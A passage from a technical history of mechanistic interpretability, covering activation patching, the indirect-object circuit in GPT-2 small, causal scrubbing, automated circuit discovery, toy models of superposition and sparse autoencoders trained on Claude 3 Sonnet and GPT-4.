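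Some of the readable neurons were quite specific. One responded to numbers only when they counted people, and three responded to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. The group also found neurons for famous people and for regions. The vision team had found similar neurons in CLIP, and this overlap is modest evidence for universality across images and text.

The rescaling step probably undid part of the gain. It enlarges a layer's output when the total is small, so a feature spread thinly over many neurons can regain its influence after the SoLU step has shrunk it. One researcher, who was not blinded, sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right" and found many more unrelated weak activations after the rescaling than before. Elhage and colleagues took this result, together with the loss and recovery of performance, as moderate evidence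 for superposition, which they later studied in toy models.

The Anthropic group later lost confidence in the blind test, because looking at strong activations shows little about what a neuron does the rest of the time. The vision team had avoided this problem in its study of ten curve neurons, but its method was slower, and the SoLU experiment covered 660 neurons. The Anthropic group returned to sampling the full range of activations in its 2023 work on sparse autoencoders.

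Recent results suggest that the neurons were easier to study than they seemed. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) builds on the 2021 framework and describes a way to use only the weights and a single sample text to find hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small that respond to the kind of text around them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits. Sparse units can still be hard to label, but part of the difficulty in 2021 came from the methods.

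### An older field with similar aims

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, tell the history from the perspective of natural language processing (NLP), their own field. NLP researchers had been publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about language since at least 2016. They trained probes, small classifiers that test whether a layer's activations contain, for instance, grammatical information. They also linked individual neurons to sentiment and syntax, and in 2019 linked attention heads to grammar through both correlation and intervention. Their BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at the field's main conferences.

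Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while working on images, to distinguish circuits from saliency maps. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer, and many researchers had come to distrust them. The circuits programme was new in computer vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that its goals and methods in language continued work already under way, and that the newcomers to language research did not engage with the people doing that work. Until mid-2023 the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers did not know the group was growing.

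This criticism applies more to the wider movement than to the 2021 paper. In that paper, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they were following earlier studies of attention heads. They discussed the logit lens, a method published by an independent blogger for reading a model's provisional prediction partway through its layers. They acknowledged that most of their mathematical observations were not new, and that Dong and colleagues had already derived the same expansion into paths. They had read the older work, but they published outside its conferences and peer review.

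Transformer interpretability therefore drew on NLP research as well as vision circuits. Olah came from vision, as did the ambition to read an algorithm from the weights and the habit of checking it on artificial inputs. But NLP researchers had already studied attention heads. The induction head is the finding most likely to have depended on the circuits group, and Saphra and Wiegreffe grant that it went beyond earlier work, which had described individual heads but not how a pair interacts. NLP researchers were also publishing on sparse representations by 2018, two years before *Zoom In* proposed unfolding a network into one unit per feature.

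## Testing circuits by intervention in small language models, 2020 to 2023

An attention head's weights show what the head could do, but in a model with MLP layers, the weights rarely show which heads produce a particular answer. Researchers therefore began changing something inside a model while it ran and checking whether the answer changed. Between 2020 and 2023, this became the usual way to look for circuits in language models, especially GPT-2 small. Researchers outside the circuits group did much of this work.

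### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The usual metric is the difference between the model's scores, or logits, for the two names:

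logit difference = score(Mary) − score(John)

A difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as likely as "John", because probabilities grow exponentially with the scores (e³ ≈ 20). With invented numbers, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. The logit difference is +3.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. The difference is −3.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one attention head at one token with the value saved in step 1. Later layers compute as usual, and the difference comes out at +1.5.
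4. Work out how much of the gap the patch closed: (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 75%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every head and token.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by running the clean prompt and inserting a corrupted activation. Restoring a clean activation tests whether that activation is enough to bring back the answer, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether the model needs the original. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to explain why the two tests can disagree. If a component needs information from both A and B to produce the answer, restoring only one of them won't bring the answer back, but corrupting either one will remove it.

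| | Restore a clean A | Insert a corrupted A |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No change, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
| C needs only one of A and B | The answer returns | No change, because B still works |

A researcher would miss A in the first case by only restoring activations, and in the second by only inserting them. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealised model, showing that whether patching a component is enough to flip a decision depends on one quantity, and whether removing it would flip the decision depends on another, generally unrelated one.

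The results also depend on the choice of prompts, because patching finds only the parts of a model that respond differently to the two prompts. Both prompts above should be followed by a name, so patching a head that only detects that a name should come next would have no effect.

### Where the method came from

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and a model's output. They took the idea of a mediator from the study of cause and effect. For example, a drug may help patients directly, but if it also gives them headaches, they may take aspirin, which has its own effect on their health. The aspirin is then a mediator between the drug and the patients' health.

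"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" (Vig et al., 2020) measured how much individual neurons and attention heads contribute to gender bias. In its main example, the model continued the prompt "The nurse said that" with "he" with a probability of 3.1% and "she" with 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passed through one neuron, Vig et al. kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it took for "man". This method is now usually called activation patching. In a related test on pronouns, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

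Meng, Bau and colleagues built on this work in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which shares an author, Yonatan Belinkov, with the earlier paper. They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. In a procedure they called causal tracing, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name and then restored one clean activation at a time.

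Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one layer's state at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention output recovered up to 1.6 points.

Meng and colleagues then rewrote weights in one MLP layer to insert new facts, and the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard test. But ordinary retraining of a single layer reached 99.6%, so the edits' success is weak evidence about where the model had stored the original facts. The use of noise is also a weakness, since Heimersheim and Nanda report that the model can recover the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker. They recommend using a real alternative prompt instead.

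### The indirect-object circuit

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, combined these interventions with the circuits group's account of attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They called the task indirect object identification, since "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

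Ordinary patching cannot distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that acts through another head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two:

1. Record the model's activations on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names.
2. Run the original sentence with the sending head's output taken from the other version and every other head held at its original output. Save the input that the receiving component would now get.
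3. Run the original sentence once more, replacing only that input, and measure the logit difference.

They worked backwards from the output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had the largest positive direct effect, and these heads put 59% of their attention on the indirect object. The researchers then looked for heads that influence where those three attend, and continued back towards the input. They ended with 26 heads in seven groups.

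| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Pass information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same thing by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
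| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers fail |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. Those heads carry two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position. Wang and colleagues patched in versions with either signal reversed and found that a simple sum predicted the result with an average error of 7% of the original score:

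logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each term is 1 when the signal is intact and −1 when it is reversed, so position matters more than the name itself.

When the researchers disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly took over. This is the "needs only one of A and B" case from the table above, so knocking out a component can make it look much less important than it is.

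### Three tests of the circuit

To disable a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average output over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about each name's role but keeps the grammar. They then set three criteria, in which F is the average logit difference, M is the whole model and C is the circuit with every other head disabled.

A circuit is **faithful** if its score, F(C), is close to the full model's score, F(M). The two scores differed by 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score. Faithfulness alone is a weak test, because a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's score.

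**Completeness** means that the circuit and the model still agree after both lose the same heads, K:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Removing the same heads from a circuit and from the full model can expose a circuit that leaves out backup heads, because the full model still performs well without its name movers and the circuit does not. The 26-head circuit did well when the researchers removed random heads or whole groups, and the simpler circuit did badly. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, the gap between the 26-head circuit and the full model reached 3.09, almost as large as the full model's whole score. The simpler circuit did about as badly.

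The third criterion, **minimality**, requires every head to make a difference in at least one setting. All 26 heads passed, though some changed the score by only about 1% of its original value.

The failed search shows that the circuit is not the whole mechanism, even on these templates. But the account did correctly predict that if the model picks the name that occurs only once, a second mention of Mary should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues conceded that people could have found such examples without the circuit.

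The study is also an early test of whether findings carry forward. Elhage and colleagues' account of two-layer models implied that the induction heads in GPT-2 small should depend on earlier previous-token heads. Wang and colleagues looked for such heads and found two, which also attended to the previous token on random text. The structure of induction heads therefore carried over to a 12-layer model, but their function changed from copying the next word to marking where the first "John" was. GPT-2 medium, the next size up, also had a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but some did not attend to either name.

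In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024), a researcher ran the model on 9 million sentences built from half of the original templates' word orders and found that it failed for a notable fraction of names, including Lisa. In two of the six published circuits covered in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, removing 20% of the connections had little effect. The IOI circuit is still used as a test case. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of how models compensate for disabled heads, uses it because researchers had already settled which head does what.

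### Causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues' three criteria concern which heads take part, so a circuit could pass them even if the researchers had misdescribed what a head does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) sets out a stricter test. The researcher writes an explanation as a diagram of what each part of the model computes and which inputs it depends on. An algorithm then replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap should make no difference.

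Suppose a model receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3, and the researcher claims that one component checks the first number. On the input (5, 6, 7), the algorithm can replace that component's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. If the researcher claims that another component is irrelevant, the algorithm can take its activation from any input. It makes all these swaps in the same run, so errors in different parts of the explanation add up.

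To test whether an activation carries relevant information, the algorithm replaces it with the real activation from a randomly chosen other input. This removes only the information, whereas setting the activation to zero or to its average can also put the model in a state that never occurs normally.

The researchers' explanations of a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance recovered between 72% and 88% of the model's performance, and the most detailed explanation recovered the least. The simple account of induction heads, tested in a two-layer attention-only model, recovered only 35%. That rose to 86% after several changes to the account, such as letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one. The 2021 explanation was therefore incomplete even for the type of model it came from. Variengien also applied the method to the indirect-object circuit, and another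 Redwood researcher later called the team's results on that task mediocre.

One of the researchers wrote a few months later that they did not know what such percentages mean, including whether 50% is good or bad. Even a high score does not guarantee a correct explanation. If two properties always occur together in the data, the method cannot show which one a component detects. An explanation can also score too well by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Few groups adopted causal scrubbing, and its results helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability research.

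### Automated circuit discovery

Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the indirect-object study, then led an attempt to remove much of the manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the common procedure in three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts and a metric, decide which units to study, and patch repeatedly until only the important connections remain. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step.

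ACDC starts with every connection in the model and works from the output back to the input. At each unit, it replaces the value from one incoming connection with the value from a corrupted prompt, then uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. ACDC permanently removes the connection if the replacement increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold.

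"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" (2023) tested ACDC, an algorithm for finding circuits, on circuits that people had already found. One was for prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On the indirect-object task, it took eight minutes to find nine attention heads, all of them among the 26 in the circuit already found by hand.

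ACDC also missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was set much lower, which kept 443 connections and brought in heads that Wang and colleagues had not described. Its results depended heavily on the metric. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the hand-made circuit and 0.5 is chance, ACDC scored 0.87 on the indirect-object task with KL divergence and 0.59 with logit difference. On the number task, it scored 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, with the original researchers' metric.

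When ACDC's circuit differs from the one researchers found by hand, the error is sometimes in the hand-made circuit. In a small model that completes Python documentation, ACDC found an attention head that the original researchers had left out and added only later. People still had to choose the behaviour and the prompts, and work out what the parts ACDC kept were doing.

### The cost of patching everything

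The example sentence has 14 tokens in GPT-2, or 15 with the usual start marker. Patching each of the 144 heads at each position takes 144 × 15 = 2,160 runs for one pair of prompts. The table is based on an assumed speed of 100 runs of GPT-2 small per second.

| Units to patch | Number | Runs per prompt pair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 2,160 | 22 seconds |
| Neurons | 36,864 | 552,960 | 1.5 hours |
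| Features in Goodfire's replacement for the MLP layers | 589,824 | 8,847,360 | 25 hours |
| Ten million features | 10,000,000 | 150,000,000 | 17 days |

A larger model also needs more computation for each run. Kimi K3 uses about 840 times as many parameters per token as GPT-2 small has. If run time grows in proportion, patching ten million features in a model that size would take about 40 years for one pair of prompts.

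Researchers could skip features that are inactive on both prompts, since swapping them changes nothing. If one in a thousand were active at each position, the 40 years would shrink to about 15 days, but averaging over 300 prompt pairs, as researchers often do, would bring it back up to 12 years. That covers only the effect of each feature on the answer. Tracing how features affect one another would mean patching the connections between them, which are far more numerous, so later work on features turned to attribution patching. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, this method estimates the effects from only two forward passes and one backward pass.

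## Superposition and sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2024

The circuits that researchers had found in GPT-2 small consisted mostly of attention heads, because nobody had a good way to interpret the neurons between them. In 2020 the vision team had attributed this kind of difficulty to superposition, on the evidence of one circuit that mixed a car feature into dog neurons. In 2022, Anthropic researchers built small networks in which they could watch superposition form. By mid-2024, researchers had used sparse autoencoders, which were designed to undo superposition, to extract millions of features from Claude and GPT-4.

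### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of numbers and then restore it. Each number in the list x stands for a feature. It is usually zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The researchers generated the inputs themselves, so they knew the true features, which nobody does for a real model. The network has fewer hidden dimensions than there are features:

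h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W gives each feature a direction in the hidden space, and Wᵀ reads each feature back along the same direction. The bias b adds a constant to each output, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training reduces the squared error between x and x′, weighted by the importance of each feature.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps as many of the most important features as it has dimensions and ignores the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on how often the features are active. A network with two hidden dimensions and five features that are always active stores two of them at right angles to each other. If the five are equally important and each is active only 5% of the time, it stores all of them, evenly spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon.

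The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden number. Each feature is active with probability p. Let the first have weight 1 and the second weight −1, with b = 0. The hidden number is then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are

x₁′ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

x₂′ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

If only x₁ is active, at 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is exactly right. If only x₂ is active, h is negative and the outputs are right again. Errors arise only when both are active. With x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3. Each output is always wrong by the smaller of the two values, which makes the squared error 2 × min(x₁, x₂)². The smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/6, so the error averages 1/3 when both features are active. That happens with probability p²:

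cost of sharing = p² × 1/3 = p²/3

The network could instead give the hidden number to x₁ and drop x₂. It would then output 0 for x₂ and be wrong whenever x₂ is active. The average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3:

cost of dropping = p × 1/3 = p/3

Sharing is therefore cheaper by a factor of 1/p. At p = 0.05, it is 20 times cheaper.

A free bias lets the network output a dropped feature's average value, p/2, instead of zero, which lowers the loss from dropping it to p/3 − p²/4. This changes little for rare features but reverses the result for features that are always active.

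| Use of the hidden number | Cost | At p = 0.05 | At p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share it, b = 0 | p²/3 | 0.0008 | 0.333 |
| Drop one feature, b = 0 | p/3 | 0.0167 | 0.333 |
| Drop one feature, free bias | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.0160 | 0.083 |

At p = 0.05, a bias barely reduces the loss from sharing. At p = 1, the best bias reduces it to about 0.14, which is still worse than dropping a feature. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without a bias exactly and found another solution for common features, in which both weights are about 0.71 and the network stores a blend of the two features. With b = 0, the loss for this solution is p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the loss from sharing when p is above 4/7.

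When many features share a few dimensions in larger toy models, some of their directions point partly the same way, so one active feature makes others look slightly active. The bias also helps here, because a small negative bias cuts off this noise, and the network learns longer weight vectors to compensate.

Elhage and colleagues also found that features that rarely occur together tend to share a dimension and point in opposite directions. This fits the 2020 guess about cars and dogs. Other toy networks computed with features in superposition as well as storing them. One learned to output the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Many neurons in these networks had one main feature and weaker secondary ones, so their strongest activations seemed to represent a single feature and their weak ones did not. Researchers had seen the same pattern in language models.

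Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the results, but all of them used toy models. Toy models can show that superposition is possible and when it helps, but not how much of it a real model has. Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes features formed were less likely to carry over to real models than superposition itself. They also expected less superposition in models whose MLP layers are divided into experts, because such models can have many neurons that are seldom active. Kimi K3 uses this design in nearly every layer, so the toy model may describe it less well than it describes the models of 2022.

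### Undoing superposition after training

Elhage and colleagues saw two ways around superposition, and the two could be combined. Researchers could train models without it, or take an ordinary model and work out afterwards which directions its features occupy. Anthropic tried the first approach for some time, with SoLU as an early attempt. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain why the group gave it up. They trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

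Their explanation uses one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on two features, even though nothing is in superposition.

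That left the second approach. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the 2023 version, x is now the list of activations from the model's layer:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first line, the encoder, computes each feature's activation. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction (d₁, d₂ and so on) by its activation and adds the results. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the total feature activation. The encoder has nearly the same form as the last step of the toy model, since both use a matrix, a bias and a ReLU to recover many features from fewer numbers. Unlike the toy model, which starts with features and compresses them, the autoencoder starts with activations that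 are already compressed.

The smallest toy case, where the layer is a single number h, also shows why the dictionary has to be larger than the layer. A dictionary with one entry, +1, can represent h only when it is positive, because feature activations can't be negative. With two entries, +1 and −1, the encoder computes f₁ = max(0, h) and f₂ = max(0, −h), which recovers both features whenever only one is active. If both are active, h doesn't contain enough information to recover them, and a larger dictionary would not help.

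When there are more directions than dimensions, the same activations can be rebuilt in many ways, most of which use many features at once. The penalty λ gives combinations with few active features a lower loss. It also makes the autoencoder underestimate every feature and miss those weaker than λ/2, because the activation that minimises the loss for a single feature of true strength a is a − λ/2. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

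Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder over stronger algorithms for the same problem, partly because a stronger method might find features that the model cannot read. The autoencoder's encoder resembles an ordinary MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at telling features apart. The autoencoder also trains easily on billions of examples.

### Where the method came from

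The mathematics is much older than the transformer. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field published work on sparse coding, which represents an image with a few active elements from a large set. When they fitted such a code to natural images, the elements resembled the edge-detecting cells of the visual cortex. In 2021, more than a year before the toy model paper, Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to the internal representations of transformers.

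Bricken brought some of this knowledge to Anthropic. His doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), describes the autoencoder work as building directly on sparse coding research about how the brain represents images. He had been a visiting researcher at Berkeley, where his collaborators included Olshausen, before starting a residency at Anthropic.

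In December 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company that later left interpretability, tested a simple sparse autoencoder on artificial data. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes how they mixed known feature directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and checked whether the autoencoder could recover them. It did, which slightly surprised the researchers because low reconstruction error does not guarantee recovery. The method still worked when the sparsity penalty varied almost tenfold, and a dictionary up to eight times larger than necessary still recovered nearly all the features. Results on a six-layer language model looked different enough from those on the artificial data that the team did not claim success.

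Conjecture's code was proprietary. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the artificial experiment with public code and mentioned that Bricken had also replicated it at Anthropic. Lee Sharkey, from the Conjecture team, then joined another group on the first of two 2023 papers that applied the method to real language models with more success. That paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), first appeared in September 2023. The group trained dictionaries on several parts of a transformer and could pinpoint the features the model used for a specific task more precisely than earlier methods could.

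Anthropic's paper followed in October. Two groups had arrived at the same method within weeks of each other, and the method had a 2021 precedent from outside the field, so its existence did not depend on any single group. The toy model's influence is easier to establish, because Conjecture presented its experiment as a response to the toy model, and Bricken and colleagues describe the independent work on autoencoders as a response to it too.

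### One layer, 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens. They then trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. In a one-layer model each feature affects the output almost directly, so the group could use the path expansion from the 2021 framework, multiplying a feature's direction by the weights that follow it to find which tokens it makes more likely.

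One feature responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in this script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98% at high activations and 25% at the lowest. To judge how much the weak activations mattered, the group weighted each activation by its size, using a type of chart from the curve detector work. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and forcing it to its maximum value made the model write in Arabic script after a list of numbers. No single neuron matches the feature. The most similar one responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and 27 neurons contribute noticeably to the feature's direction.

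The group chose the Arabic feature because it was easy to test. To assess ordinary features, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activations. The median feature scored 12, where a score above 8 meant that he found it quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not even guess what it represented. Given a description, Claude picked out the tokens that a feature favoured with 74% accuracy and those that a neuron favoured with 58% accuracy; guessing would have given 50%.

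Larger dictionaries divide features into narrower ones. The smallest dictionary has one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while the dictionary with 4,096 features has three and the next size up has many more. One large dictionary contains over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. The number of features is therefore partly the researcher's choice, which complicates any claim that two models share a feature. Bricken and colleagues compared two models and found an Arabic feature in each, with activations that correlated at 0.91. But the models differed only in their random starting weights, so this is a weak test of universality.

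Features might also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. To check, the group shuffled the trained model's weights and ran the same procedure on it. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and others made little sense. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found that standard measures of autoencoder quality are broadly similar for random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. A good interpretability score therefore does not show that a feature is part of what the model has learned to compute. A feature's effect on the model's output is better evidence, because the autoencoder never sees that output during training, and the Arabic feature does well on that test.

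### From four layers to Claude and GPT-4

Before training autoencoders on a commercial model, Anthropic studied how to divide computation between the number of features and the number of training steps. The April 2024 edition of its *Circuits Updates* describes experiments on a four-layer transformer, in which the computation needed for a run grows with the product of the two. The researchers varied both and looked for the combination that reached a given loss with the least computation. They also changed the sparsity penalty to multiply each feature's activation by the length of its direction, so the directions no longer needed a fixed length.

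The same edition shows the trade-off that the penalty controls, with figures for dictionaries of 131,072 features trained on the four-layer model's residual stream.

| Penalty λ | Average features active per token | Normalised reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

Explanations with fewer features are easier to read and leave more of the activation unexplained. The researchers settled on 5 as a reasonable default.

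Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because it is smaller than an MLP layer and partly because they expected to find abstract features there. As they increased the computation used for training, loss fell as a power law, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps.

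For "Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024), Anthropic researchers trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet. Each used fewer than 300 features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Earlier interpretability work had found similar neurons in CLIP. Other features represent transport infrastructure, errors in code and sarcasm, and changing their values changed the model's behaviour accordingly. The researchers also found features for deception and power-seeking, but cautioned that a model can represent lying without lying itself.

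A few weeks later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. The group included Gabriel Goh, who had worked on InceptionV1 in Olah's team. Instead of using a penalty, the researchers had the encoder keep only the k largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features directly and avoids shrinking their activations.

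Large dictionaries also tend to contain dead features, which never activate in a test on 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced their number by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

| Model | Dictionary size | Dead features | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
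| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, also from 2024, is a public set of more than 400 autoencoders. It covers every layer of two of the company's open models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and some layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. Each encoder leaves an activation unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, which also avoids the shrinkage. Gemma Scope let outside researchers study features without training their own autoencoders, though only in models well below the frontier.

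Even the largest dictionaries seemed far from complete. In the July edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah noted that the Claude dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He estimated that the model had at least a hundred times more features than the group had found, and compared the rare ones to dark matter. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to train a dictionary on GPT-4 grew roughly as the 0.65th power of the dictionary's size. Computation is proportional to features times tokens, so a dictionary a hundred times larger would take about 2,000 times the computation if that trend held for Claude.

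### The reconstruction-loss objection

The simplest check on an autoencoder is to replace the model's activations with the reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. Researchers often report the result as the share of the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss with layer zeroed − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with layer zeroed − normal loss)

Gao and colleagues got 98.2% for GPT-4 by this measure, but argued that the number was misleading. Setting the whole residual stream to zero makes a model's predictions so poor that nearly any reconstruction looks good in comparison. If a model's normal loss is 2 and its loss with the stream zeroed is 12, a score of 98.2% means a loss of 2.18 with the reconstruction, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 16%. Large language models improve slowly with training, so a difference of that size can represent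 a lot of computation. When the researchers converted the actual loss into training computation, GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

The measure also makes results from different places in a model hard to compare. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with 4,096 features and 94.5% with 131,072. They zeroed only the MLP layer and left the rest of the model working, so their 79% could be a better result than a higher figure for a whole residual stream.

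The objection is that a tool that discards so much does not explain the model. The problem is worse for circuits, because tracing one through several layers means inserting several autoencoders, each with its own error. The discarded part may also matter more than its size suggests. A model can get most common predictions right with a fraction of its components, so the missing features could include much of what distinguishes a frontier model from a weaker one.

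The main reply is that a dictionary should be judged by whether people can describe its features accurately and use them to predict or change what the model does, not by how well it reconstructs activations. A layer's own neurons reconstruct it perfectly but explain little. Gao and colleagues note that a dictionary of unlimited size could also reconstruct the layer perfectly with one active feature per token, by giving every possible activation its own entry, and that it would be useless too. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is still real even though the dictionary lacks one for a coffee shop. Olah's argument about rare features also suggests a harmless reason for part of the gap, namely that the dictionaries are still too small.

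This reply works for claims about particular features, but it is much weaker for the original purpose Elhage and colleagues gave for undoing superposition. They wanted to list all of a model's features so that people could show that certain harmful computations were absent. An incomplete dictionary can't support that conclusion, since a harmful feature might be among those it misses. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reported both the loss of performance and the difficulty of interpreting many of the features.

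*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) tried to narrow the gap by adjusting the language model to suit the autoencoder. This helps make the model easier to study, but the adjusted model differs slightly from the one people use. In 2025, practical tests of whether features are useful enough despite the gap gave weak results on several tasks.

### Back to InceptionV1

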